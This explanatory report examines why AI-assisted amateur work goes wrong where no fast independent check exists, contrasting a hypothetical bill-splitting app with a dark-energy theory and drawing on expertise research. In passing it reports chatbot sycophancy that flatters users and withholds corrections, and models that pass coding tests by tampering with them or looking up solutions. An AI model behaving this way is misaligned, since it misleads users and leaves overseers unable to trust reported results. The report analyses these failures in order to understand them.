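# Why AI-assisted amateur work fails differently where feedback is slow or missing

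## Two projects by the same amateur, and the argument to be tested

People with no training in a field now use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT to produce computer programs, mathematical proofs, court filings and theories of physics, all of which used to require training. Some of this work is good, but much of it contains mistakes, and how soon a mistake becomes visible depends heavily on the field. In some fields it soon causes an obvious failure, and the author fixes it or gives up, while in others no failure appears for months or years and the author keeps building on the mistake.

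In this report, an amateur is someone who works in a field without the training or track record to judge the quality of their work unaided, whatever their intelligence or general education. A surgeon who writes software is an amateur, and so is a software engineer with a theory of consciousness.

Comparing two projects by the same person helps show how the field affects the outcome. Hanne, a hypothetical veterinary nurse, cannot program and has studied physics only at school. She starts two projects with the same chatbot. One is an app to split bills with the three friends who share her flat, and the other is a theory to explain dark energy. She takes equal care over both and starts each with one wrong assumption.

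### The app

Hanne describes what she wants, the chatbot generates the code, and she tries it out without reading it. Andrej Karpathy, an experienced programmer, named this way of working "vibe coding" in February 2025. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, vibe coding suits people with no programming knowledge who want applications for their own use.

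Her first message says that four people live in the flat, so the app should divide every bill by four. The reply praises the plan as simple and fair. In the finished app, the user ticks a box for each person who shared an expense. The app then divides the bill by four and charges that amount to each person ticked. This works for nine days, because all four flatmates share the rent, electricity and internet. On the tenth day Hanne pays €72 for a dinner with two of the others and ticks three boxes. The app charges each of the three €18 and shows a total of €54 below the €72 bill.

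She doesn't know which line of the code is wrong, but she doesn't need to, because she can see that €18 is missing. She tells the chatbot what happened, it replaces the four in the code with the number of ticks, and the next attempt gives €24 each and €72 altogether. The earlier bills were already right, and the change doesn't affect them. The mistake lasted ten days and spoiled one entry, and fixing it took a few minutes.

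### The theory

Dark energy is whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) describes how two teams announced in early 1998 that exploding stars seemed to be racing away from Earth, driven by an unidentified repellent force. In the standard model of cosmology, dark energy makes up about 68% of the universe. Its nature is unknown, but the simplest candidate is an energy of empty space that does not thin out as space expands.

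Hanne's idea starts from the fact that light stretches to longer wavelengths as it crosses an expanding universe, and that light of longer wavelength carries less energy. She learned at school that energy never disappears, so she assumes the lost energy must go somewhere. She proposes that it goes into space itself and pushes space apart.

The assumption is wrong. General relativity, the theory of gravity on which modern cosmology rests, has no law that keeps the total energy of light constant in an expanding universe, so there is no leftover energy to account for. A cosmologist would probably stop reading at the sentence that states the assumption, but Hanne has no reason to, because conservation of energy is about the most certain physics she knows.

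The chatbot again replies warmly and turns her idea into an equation with one adjustable number, which sets how strongly the lost energy pushes on space. In the first week Hanne asks what value would produce the observed 68%. She gets one and counts the match as a success, although the number could have been adjusted to match almost any percentage.

In the second week she reads that dark energy may be weakening. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reported that a survey of millions of galaxies suggests the universe behaves differently from what current theories predict. Her theory can explain the weakening, because as light grows weaker it has less energy left to lose, so the push declines. If the news had been that dark energy was growing, she could have explained that too, by saying that the lost energy piles up over time.

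In the third week she adds a chapter on black holes and another on the moments after the Big Bang, and both treat the returned energy as an established fact. By the thirtieth she has forty pages, with numbered equations and a bibliography, and everything after the first page depends on it.

This also has a name, vibe physics. *Microdosing Vibe Physics* (4 gravitons, 2025), a blog post by a former physicist, discusses people who do theoretical physics by chatting with an AI, and notes that they tend to supply the ideas and leave the checking to the AI. The post is from August 2025, and its low opinion of what an AI can check is now dated. Its remark about praise has held up better. A chatbot's compliments and a list of supposedly related papers make a crackpot theory seem more secure without making it any sounder. Hanne would not be alone, since *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably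 isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) was written for a growing number of people who wrongly believed they had made such a breakthrough.

An observation could hardly have stopped Hanne within the month. The galaxy survey that Quanta Magazine describes took twenty years. Its final results, released in November 2026, do not quite fit the leading theory, and the question that exploding stars raised in 1998 is still open. Cosmologists wait that long for evidence even about theories that make precise predictions, and Hanne's theory makes no prediction that she could check within days.

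### What the chatbot is, and what counts as a check

The chatbot in both projects runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which word (or piece of a word) is likely to come next. It writes a reply by repeating that prediction. The text it continues contains everything Hanne has typed, including her wrong assumption. Developers also train the model on people's judgements of its replies, so that it produces more of what people rate highly. Models trained this way can be very good at programming and physics, and many can run code or search the web.

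People also like agreement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) attributes chatbots' enthusiasm partly to training on human feedback. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

Researchers define sycophancy differently. Cheng (2025) applies the word to excessive agreement, flattery or validation, which can occur even where no fact is in dispute, while Batista and Griffiths put more emphasis on the harm to truthfulness. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, point out that the label has covered anything from agreeing with a false claim to withholding corrective feedback. Hanne received compliments but no warning about the conservation of energy. The missing warning probably did her more harm, because she could have discounted the compliments.

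Ground truth is the facts that determine whether a claim or product is correct, whatever its author or the AI says. For the app, it is what each flatmate owes, given the receipts and who was at dinner. For the theory, it is how the universe has expanded, and why. The projects differ in whether anything checks the work against ground truth while Hanne is still working.

A check is anything independent of both the author and the assisting AI that can reject wrong work, such as a test, an experiment, a court or an expert. The restaurant bill is a check because neither Hanne nor the chatbot wrote it, and it can show that the app is wrong. The match with the 68% is not a check, because the comparison could hardly have gone against her. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure is not a check either, because the chatbot is not independent. eggsyntax recommends showing the work to a fresh model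 with no memory of the project, and warns against taking any criticism back to the chatbot that helped. If that chatbot has misled its user once, it will probably do so again by producing reasons why the criticism is mistaken.

Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who is 80% sure of each of a hundred claims is right on about eighty of them. Suppose that on the first evening Hanne is 70% sure that her app will get the sums right and 30% sure of her theory. Her confidence in the app drops at the dinner and recovers as new bills come out correctly. Her confidence in the theory reaches 90% by the end of the month, although nothing has happened to make the theory more likely to be true. A single case cannot establish poor calibration, since people who are 90% sure should sometimes be wrong, but it would be established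 by a hundred people like Hanne, each 90% sure of their own theory and nearly all mistaken.

### Four premises and a conclusion

The contrast between the two projects suggests a general argument.

1. Amateurs make errors that they cannot see.
2. The AI adds fluent output, and its approval is weak evidence that the work is right.
3. Where a fast, independent check exists, it removes many errors, whatever the author believes.
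4. Where no such check exists, errors survive, later work comes to rest on them, and the author's confidence grows.

AI-assisted amateur work therefore fails differently across fields. Where a fast check exists, errors tend to show up early and affect only a small part of the work, as with the missing €18. Without one, they tend to go unnoticed for a long time and cause further errors, as with the forty pages.

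Amateurs miss errors because spotting an error usually takes the same knowledge that would have prevented it. In *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It’s Wrong* (2026), the former physicist 4 gravitons addresses readers who send him discoveries they made with AI. He argues that someone who doesn't know which specialist to write to evidently doesn't read papers in the field, and so is more likely to have talked themselves into nonsense they lack the expertise to evaluate.

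The same limitation applies to errors that the AI introduces. Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, describes in *vibe physics* how he produced a physics paper with Anthropic's model Claude over 110 drafts. He found the model impressively capable but sloppy enough that he needed his own expertise to judge its accuracy. Without that expertise, Hanne might well have been satisfied with the first draft.

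Tidy code and well-set equations used to be some evidence that the author knew the subject, but AI now lets anyone produce them. Approval is informative only to the extent that right ideas get more of it than wrong ones. Hanne's plan for the app and her theory of dark energy were both received warmly, though each contained a serious mistake. This premise can hold even when the AI's work is good. The chatbot wrote a working app and presumably did the algebra in the theory correctly. The mistakes were in what Hanne had asked it to work from.

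The important words in the premise about checks are "whatever the author believes". The dinner bill exposed Hanne's mistake without requiring her to be humble or know anything about sycophancy. "Fast" is best read relative to the pace of the work, so a check is fast if its result arrives before much else depends on the error. A month was too long for Hanne, though a year may be fast enough for someone who builds slowly.

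When no check flags an error, the author may start building on it. This might be called a silent error. The author need not be foolish to grow more confident. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a rational reasoner becomes surer of her hypothesis without getting nearer the truth if she treats examples chosen to fit it as independent evidence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion from a formal model of conversations with a chatbot.

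Hanne's blindness to her own errors and the chatbot's easy approval were the same in both projects, so the difference in how they ended must come from the checks. This can be tested. If it is right, an amateur theory that gains a fast check should start to fail the way the app did, and software whose faults don't show when it runs should fail the way the theory did. Hanne made one mistake in each project, so the argument does not depend on theories containing more mistakes than apps.

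All four premises face serious objections. AI may now be competent enough to catch the errors that amateurs cannot see. In *I Paid the Clanker*, published by the physics research funder FQxI, Garrett Lisi describes how an AI agent claimed the $100 he had offered in 2007 for finding sign errors in his physics notes. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90% of a set of unpublished research problems. Models may also have become less agreeable as developers learned about sycophancy, in which case their approval would mean more than it used to. Fast checks such as tests miss a great deal. *Vibe Coding* warns that errors in AI-generated software "may not be manifest to the user", so Hanne's app could be exposing her flatmates' finances to strangers even if every total is right. And even in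 a field where observations take decades, experts and communities can reject a bad idea in an afternoon if they are willing to read it.

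## When experience makes people expert

A cosmologist could reject Hanne's theory in an afternoon because she would recognise the mistake on its first page. Hanne has the same kind of skill in her own field. After years as a veterinary nurse, she can probably tell from across the room that a dog is not waking from its anaesthetic as it should. Both women gained this skill through experience, but in some jobs people work for decades without getting better at the judgements their work requires.

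Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust experienced people. Gary Klein studied professionals at work and was impressed. Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which intuitive judgement was often flawed. The two compared their views over several years and were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) came out of that work.

### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

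Klein's early subjects were fireground commanders, who lead crews at burning buildings. Most of them thought of only one option under time pressure, though Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare two. The commanders recognised the situation from more than a decade of experience, imagined carrying out the plan that came to mind, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. They could often anticipate how flames would spread or notice signs that a house was about to collapse.

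Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could likewise tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and found a range of signs that the nurses had been using. Some of these signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

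Kahneman and Klein explain both cases as recognition. Something in the situation calls up a pattern from memory, much as a small child sees that an animal is a dog without being able to say why. This can work only if the situation contains cues that actually indicate what is going on, and the person has had an adequate chance to learn them through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback.

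They call an environment "high-validity" if it has "stable relationships between objectively identifiable cues and subsequent events", or between cues and the results of possible actions. Validity in this sense does not depend on the observer. A building about to collapse very likely gives early signs, whether or not anyone in the street can read them.

Kahneman and Klein's main example of the opposite is share prices. If public information showed that a share was going to rise, buyers would already have bid up its price, so even someone who picks shares for twenty years can learn almost nothing from the cues available. They put long-range political forecasting in the same category. They cite a study by Philip Tetlock in which highly educated and experienced people made long-term forecasts no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that the task is impossible, because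 no one could have foreseen a century that would have gone so differently if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls.

The experts' failure doesn't quite prove that long-term politics is unpredictable. Waters and Gobet, in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, agree that it may be largely unpredictable, but point out that a forecaster also sees very few comparable cases. Even if a weak pattern existed, nobody would get enough practice to learn it.

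### Why feeling sure is a poor guide

As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After watching a candidate in field tests and interviewing him, Kahneman felt that he knew the man and could predict how well the man would do in training and in combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Even knowing this, Kahneman felt just as sure about each new candidate. He called this the "illusion of validity".

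Kahneman and Klein trace the problem to how confidence arises, drawing partly on a 1978 paper by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth. People's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, and much less on how good it is, so weak, redundant evidence makes them too confident. Hanne's chapters on black holes and the Big Bang agreed with her first chapter because she had derived them from it. They added no evidence, but forty consistent pages could easily feel better supported than one.

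A wrong intuition also feels no different from a right one. Kahneman and Klein give the well-known example of a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, with the bat costing a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Checking takes a few seconds, yet roughly half the students at leading American universities gave the intuitive wrong answer, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones. People who feel sure often seem to skip even a very easy check.

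Luck can produce the same feeling of certainty. When many people try to predict unpredictable events, some will be right several times in a row, and Kahneman and Klein expect them to mistake this for skill. They therefore recommend ignoring how certain a person sounds and judging an intuition by the environment it came from and the person's chances to learn that environment.

Some professionals seem to know where their competence ends. Klein found that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests to judge matters outside their own area. They work with standard methods and clear feedback, and their errors have direct consequences. This fieldwork observation doesn't establish the cause, but it suggests that feedback can teach people the limits of a skill as well as the skill itself.

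### Roulette, poker and typhoid

Chess combines validity, good feedback and practice. Everything relevant is on the board, the player often suffers for a bad move within minutes, and a keen player gets through thousands of games. People can then easily treat the three as one thing and call it experience.

Waters and Gobet point out that a roulette player has excellent feedback and unlimited practice, but nothing to learn. He sees exactly where the ball lands within seconds, and he can watch as many spins as he likes. If the wheel is fair, however, nothing he can observe beforehand is connected with where the ball will land. Problem gamblers still see patterns and keep betting on them.

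Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. That seems to contradict this, but the difference is mostly in wording. They mean accurate feedback about relationships in the world. A roulette wheel shows the winning number accurately, but there are no such relationships to learn from it.

Poker has valid cues, but its outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a good player makes a bet that wins 60% of the time. If she judged the decision by one hand, she would wrongly think it was a mistake four times out of ten. Over several hundred such bets, the difference between good and bad ones becomes clear. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment because players can get better at identifying favourable bets, even though no bet is safe. Quick results are less useful in poker than in arithmetic, because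 a player needs many of them to learn anything.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Hogarth gives an example from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas, about an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. The doctor felt the patient's tongue with his fingers to confirm it, and the patient then fell ill. He was giving patients the disease because he didn't wash his hands between examinations.

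This doctor had plenty of practice and clear feedback, and typhoid has early signs that a physician can learn. But his own examinations were producing the results that seemed to prove him right, and each new case gave him more reason to trust his intuition. To test it, he would have had to make predictions about patients and then not touch them. Hanne's match with the observed 68% had a similar flaw, because she had chosen the number in her equation to produce it.

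Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, calls a learning environment kind if people receive accurate and timely feedback, and wicked if feedback is lacking or misleading. He adds that people in a wicked environment can learn to be confident in responses that are quite inaccurate.

### How predictability limits accuracy

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, includes a formula for how much of a person's accuracy comes from the person and how much from the task. Suppose Hanne estimates how long each dog will take to wake up, using its age, weight and temperature. Both the real waking time and her estimate depend partly on these cues. She will be accurate if her estimates depend on them in the same way as the waking times do.

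To measure this, researchers fit two weighted sums of the same cues, one that comes as close as possible to the real outcomes and one that comes as close as possible to the person's judgements. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the resulting equation:

r = G · Re · Rs + C · √((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

- r is accuracy, measured as the correlation between judgements and outcomes. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.
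- Re is the predictability of the environment, or how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the real outcomes.
- Rs is the person's consistency, or how closely her judgements follow a weighted sum of her own. It falls if she gives two similar dogs very different estimates.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two sums. It is high if she gives the cues the weights they deserve.
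- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if she picks up something real that the sums miss, such as a cue that nobody recorded.

Suppose that Hanne is very good at this, with G = 0.95 and Rs = 0.9, and that C = 0, so the second half of the equation is zero. If waking times are highly predictable, with Re = 0.95, her accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.81. If she instead estimates how many years each healthy puppy will live, which the same cues hardly predict (Re = 0.2), her accuracy falls to 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.17, although she is as skilled and careful as before.

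Trying harder would not help her much, because even with perfect matching and perfect consistency she would only reach 0.20. A careless colleague with G = 0.5 and Rs = 0.6 would do better on the waking times, at about 0.29.

The limit can change, because Re describes a particular set of cues. If someone discovered a blood test that predicted lifespan, Re would rise for everyone who used it. A judge can also beat the weighted sum by noticing things it leaves out. In the studies Karelaia and Hogarth collected, C averaged 0.17 for expert judges. A C of that size would raise Hanne's accuracy for the puppies from 0.17 to about 0.24, which is still low.

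A computer that uses the same cues has the same limit, but it is more consistent, because a fixed formula always gives the same answer to the same case. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between human judgement and mechanical prediction, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The mechanical method did better in 63, people did better in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. In many of these tasks the formulas were also often wrong, but less often than the clinicians.

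Karelaia and Hogarth's data partly support this picture. They pooled almost 320,000 individual judgements from 259 task environments in 78 papers. Average accuracy was 0.55. Accuracy correlated with predictability (0.40), but more strongly with matching (0.77) and consistency (0.52). They concluded that predictability undoubtedly limits accuracy but explained little of the variation in results across these studies.

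That may be because of the tasks researchers chose. About four-fifths of them came from laboratories, and average predictability was high, at 0.79, so the results are a weak guide to tasks with almost no predictability. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) compared weather forecasts of temperature with forecasts of rain and snow. Accuracy depended much more on the task than on the forecaster, and predictability was an excellent indicator of how accurate the forecasts would be.

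Two of Karelaia and Hogarth's other findings are harder to reconcile with the idea that feedback makes people expert. After allowing for differences between the tasks, they found that experts judged more consistently than novices but no more accurately. They also found no evidence that telling people the outcomes of their judgements helped them learn, although telling them how the cues were related to the outcome did help.

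Earlier experiments had suggested that people can learn simple tasks, such as those with two cues, from outcomes alone, but not complicated and uncertain ones. The learning experiments averaged only about a hundred trials, which is very little compared with a fire commander's decade of experience. Even so, they are a reason to doubt that people become skilled just by repeatedly finding out whether they were right, since they may also need to find out why.

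### Why physicists count as good experts

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that an expert's competence depends partly on whether the task has suitable characteristics. According to Kahneman and Klein's account of his review of the evidence on many professions, he found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

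The occupations on the good list meet the conditions for skill fairly well. A grain inspector sees the same kind of thing every day, and it doesn't change while he looks at it. A personnel selector, by contrast, has to predict people's behaviour and never learns how the candidates she rejected would have done.

But physicists and astronomers are on the good list too, so Hanne's two projects are hard to explain by saying that programming gives good feedback and physics gives bad feedback. If physics as a whole were a bad place to learn, we wouldn't expect physicists to become experts.

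Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors can be good with hard data, such as the money customers owe a company, and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule in most professions. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019) note in *Domain General Models of Expertise* that some musicians are strong at playing from memory, sight-reading and improvising, while others are good at one and weak at another.

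Differences in feedback can make the same person skilled at one part of a job and poor at another. Waters and Gobet, following Kahneman, use the example of a psychotherapist, who sees at once how a patient reacts to a remark but is unlikely to find out whether the treatment worked in the long run. She may become very good at conducting sessions but stay poor at predicting who will recover. Her success in sessions can make her overconfident in her predictions, because both feel to her like knowing her patients.

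The same distinction applies in physics. A physics student spends years on problems with known answers, and soon finds out which ones she got wrong and usually why. By the end she can see at a glance that an equation has the wrong units or that an argument contradicts relativity. Physicists also try to work out what dark energy is, which is a very different task. Nobody knows the answer, the evidence takes decades to arrive, and a physicist may see only one or two such questions settled in her career.

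A cosmologist can therefore judge Hanne's theory very well without knowing what dark energy is. Hanne made a mistake about the conservation of energy, which general relativity settles and students learn about. If her theory had contained no such mistake and fitted all the observations so far, a cosmologist's opinion of it would have been less reliable, though still much more reliable than Hanne's.

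In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, Brooker (2019) quotes a later paper in which Hogarth and two colleagues divide inference into two settings, one where people acquire information and one where they use it. Physicists acquire much of their skill on solved problems and use some of it on unsolved ones, so how well that skill works depends on how similar the unsolved problems are to the solved ones.

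Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an article from a business publication, describes programming as a well-structured field because a loop works the same way in every program. But each new feature is different, and how long it takes depends on the state of the existing code and how well the team understands the problem. An excellent programmer can therefore still be bad at predicting when the code will be finished. For this reason, the comparison between dividing a restaurant bill and explaining dark energy is useful for those two tasks but shouldn't be extended to everything that programmers and physicists do.

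### Are "kind" and "wicked" too coarse?

Commoncog objects to calling whole fields kind or wicked. Hogarth was writing about the conditions under which people learn, which can be bad even in a field full of valid cues. His example is the emergency-room physician, who can learn to read the symptoms of disease but rarely sees how a treatment turned out, because patients go home or move to another ward. The hospital could change this by sending the outcomes back to the physician. Waters and Gobet make the same distinction, noting that a learning environment can improve or get worse, whereas the regularity of a task is a fact about the task. A fair roulette wheel, for example, stays unpredictable even if people keep better records of its results.

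Hogarth uses "wicked" for both missing and misleading feedback. Waters and Gobet call feedback "unkind" when it is delayed or inconsistent, and "wicked" only when it is wrong. The emergency-room physician may fail to learn something and could well be aware of it, whereas the typhoid doctor learned something false from what looked like good evidence. They would also need different remedies, because the physician lacks results, while more results of the same kind would only have made the typhoid doctor more confident.

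These objections are right about the labels, but the conditions for skill still hold. Cues, feedback and practice have to be assessed separately for each task. Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010) argue similarly in *Expertise of Court Judges* that expert performance is best assessed through the specific tasks experts in a field have to do.

Commoncog reproduces the questions Hogarth suggested for deciding whether to trust an intuition. They include how often the person has made this kind of judgement before, whether she really knows her track record, how clear and quick the feedback was, whether anything compromised it, and how much was luck.

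Hanne could give good answers about the dogs. She has watched hundreds of them wake up, and each time she knew within the hour whether her impression had been right. It should still worry her a little that when she thinks a dog is in trouble, she calls the vet, who treats it, so she seldom learns whether it would have recovered anyway. She has no track record on dark energy, where she has judged only one theory, her own.

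## How a check stops errors, and how errors build up without one

Hanne needed years of practice to judge how a dog is waking up, but she fixed her app without knowing how to program. She saw that €18 was missing, and the chatbot changed the code. She might well make the same kind of mistake in her next app. Research on expertise is about how people learn from feedback, and Hanne learned almost nothing from the dinner, but the feedback still got her a working app.

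### Filtering and teaching

Feedback can filter, by rejecting a bad product, and it can teach, by building the skill to avoid the next one. A compiler, the program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, can filter without teaching. It rejects code with a missing bracket every time, even if the author never learns where brackets go. A weather forecaster gets feedback that teaches but doesn't filter. If she promises a dry Saturday and it rains, she may forecast better next time, but people have already gone out without coats.

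Experiments on movement show that feedback can improve performance while it lasts but leave people little better, or even worse, than others once it stops. In *Baseline GABA+ levels in areas associated with sensorimotor control*, one group practised a task with live feedback on a screen, while another saw feedback only after each attempt. The group with live feedback did better while it was on the screen, but worse once the researchers removed it. *Acoustic spectral feedback in vocal learning*, a review of research on singers, describes a group that did better during ten weeks of live visual feedback but ended up close to the control group after it stopped. But in *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people who received sound feedback all the time remembered a new arm movement better than people who received it half the time.

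An amateur depends mostly on filtering, because she starts with little skill and one project seldom gives her enough practice to gain more. Filtering also works with less detailed feedback. People may need to know why they were wrong to learn from a mistake, but Hanne could reject the app without knowing that.

### What makes a check good

To protect an amateur well, a check should be fast, cheap, clear to a layperson, hard to game, and independent of both the author and the AI. It should also detect most of the errors that matter. A check that lacks just one of these qualities can fail to protect an amateur.

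Suppose Hanne asks the chatbot to write tests for her app. They are free, run in a second and show green or red. But if the chatbot writes them from her first message, one of them will confirm that three people who share a €72 dinner owe €18 each. These tests look like a check, but by the definition used so far they aren't one, because they aren't independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Whatever verifies an agent's work often relies on the same information as the agent.

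An amateur winemaker has a clear but slow check on his work. When he opens a bottle after ten years, anyone can taste whether it has turned to vinegar, but by then he has made nine more vintages the same way. Someone who builds his own car could get a clear answer within a second about whether the seat-belt mountings hold, by crashing it into a wall with a dummy in the seat, but the test would destroy the car.

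How clear a test result is depends on who reads it. Suppose a laboratory tests the water from a home-made filter and lists arsenic at 30 micrograms per litre. A chemist would know that this is three times the World Health Organization's guideline value, but the filter's owner sees a small number in a list of twenty and may drink the water.

A spelling checker is instant and free but lacks coverage. It accepts "give the dog 50 mg" as readily as "give the dog 5 mg". Software tests catch much more but still miss many errors. SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, accepts a change to a program if it passes tests written by the program's developers. *SWE-ABS* (2026) points out that such tests may never run the code that the change affects, or may accept behaviour that only looks right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers added tests designed to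 catch plausible but wrong changes, the stronger tests rejected 19.71% of the changes that had passed before, and the top score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

An AI model can game a check even when the person using it is honest. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) found that AI models sometimes passed programming tests by looking up the finished solution or tampering with the tests. On three versions of SWE-bench, a model solved 28.57% of the tasks through such shortcuts. The team cut this to 0.56% by filtering out badly designed training tasks and monitoring the model's behaviour. An amateur who never reads the code would see only that the tests had passed.

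The Qwen Team argues that most available checks have some weakness. Tests are easy to run and fairly hard to game, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. AI judges cover more, but a model can learn to exploit them. Human experts are thorough and hard to fool, but there are too few of them. The team adds that people often can't say everything they want until a counterexample reveals what they left out. The dinner for three was such a counterexample, and Hanne found it by luck.

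### Thirty steps with and without a check

A simple model shows how much coverage matters. Suppose a project has thirty steps, each of which depends on the one before and has a 10% chance of containing an error. A check catches a share c of the errors as they occur. A step then leaves an uncaught error behind with probability 0.1 × (1 − c), and the chance that no error survives all thirty steps is

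(1 − 0.1(1 − c))^30

The table gives the result for several values of c, and also for authors who make fewer errors.

| Share of errors caught (c) | 10% error rate per step | 5% error rate | 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 23% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 21% | 47% | 86% |
| 0.80 | 55% | 74% | 94% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 93% | 99% |

With a 10% error rate, the author makes three errors on average, however good the check is. A good check (c = 0.95) leaves 86% of such projects free of errors, while a poor one (c = 0.05) leaves only 5% free of them. To reach 86% through care alone, an author with the poor check would have to cut her error rate from one in ten steps to about one in 190.

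These error rates are invented, but researchers have measured similar ones for spreadsheets. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that 967 people in 14 laboratory studies made errors in 3.9% of cells on average. At that rate, a chain of 100 cells would be error-free less than 2% of the time. Intensive inspections found errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets in real use.

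People also find fewer mistakes than they expect. In nine experiments, inspectors found about 60% of the errors in spreadsheets, and a person inspecting program code alone finds only 20% to 40%. Panko says that people know which errors they have fixed but don't know how many remain, so fixing a few can make them too confident.

In the research Panko reviews, beginners typically make only about twice as many errors as experienced people. But these studies mostly concern people who have learned how to do the task, so they may understate how much worse off amateurs are than professionals. Hanne's belief about energy was a different kind of error, and she could have reread her forty pages all year without noticing it.

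Delay also adds rework. Suppose an author who finds an error k steps late has to redo k steps, because they all depend on it. If a check finds three errors one step late, she repeats about three steps. If it finds each of them ten steps late, she repeats about thirty, which is as much work as the whole project.

In professional software, delay seems to do less harm than this. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 projects and found that problems developers fixed in a later phase did not consistently take more effort. Many software engineers believe the opposite, but most of the evidence the researchers could trace for that belief was decades old. They suggest that modern tools have made programs easier to change. All the projects followed the same disciplined development process, so the finding may not apply to an amateur who can't read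 her own code.

It does show that k should count the steps that depend on an error rather than the days that pass. Only one entry in Hanne's app depended on the app's error, whereas almost all of her theory depended on the theory's error.

### When errors depend on each other

The formula treats errors as independent, but an amateur's errors often have a common cause. Suppose that nine amateurs in ten make no mistakes, while the tenth has a false belief that causes an error at every step. The average error rate is still 10% per step. Without a check, 90% of the projects are free of errors, whereas the formula gives 4%. The other 10% are wrong from beginning to end. The formula can therefore overstate how many projects contain errors and understate how many errors those projects contain.

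*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, also treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption that the evidence has not confirmed. It notes that long tasks tend to either go fine or fail catastrophically.

A check can also miss the same kind of error every time. However many restaurant bills Hanne enters, she will never learn from them that strangers can see the flatmates' finances. A check that catches 95% of errors across all projects may catch none of the errors in her project.

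One error can also make others more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had language models keep a running total of numbers. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best model in one comparison had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect, so it may matter less with current chatbots.

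Researchers still disagree about whether failure becomes more or less likely as a task goes on. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's risk of failure stays constant. He withdrew the idea in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a new analysis suggested that the risk falls. Zhao argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that such data can't settle the matter. If agents fail the hard tasks early, the tasks that remain are easier, so the average risk falls even if no single task gets safer. In Zhao's own experiments, two models made more errors on the same opening steps when the task had twice as many steps.

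The formula also gives every step equal weight, but an early error can affect more of the work than a late one. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through, and its effects often became visible only much later. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents ignore such evidence in general. Still, evidence of an error is of little use as a check if nothing makes the author respond to it.

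Later work can even hide the original error. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how agents reuse an early mistake as if it were correct, producing results that are "internally consistent yet fundamentally wrong". Hanne's theory had the same problem.

An early error doesn't have to ruin a project if the author can find and fix it. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of causing permanent failure. If errors are never fixed, about 10% of runs survive a hundred steps. About 60% survive if each step also has a 25% chance of finding and fixing an existing error.

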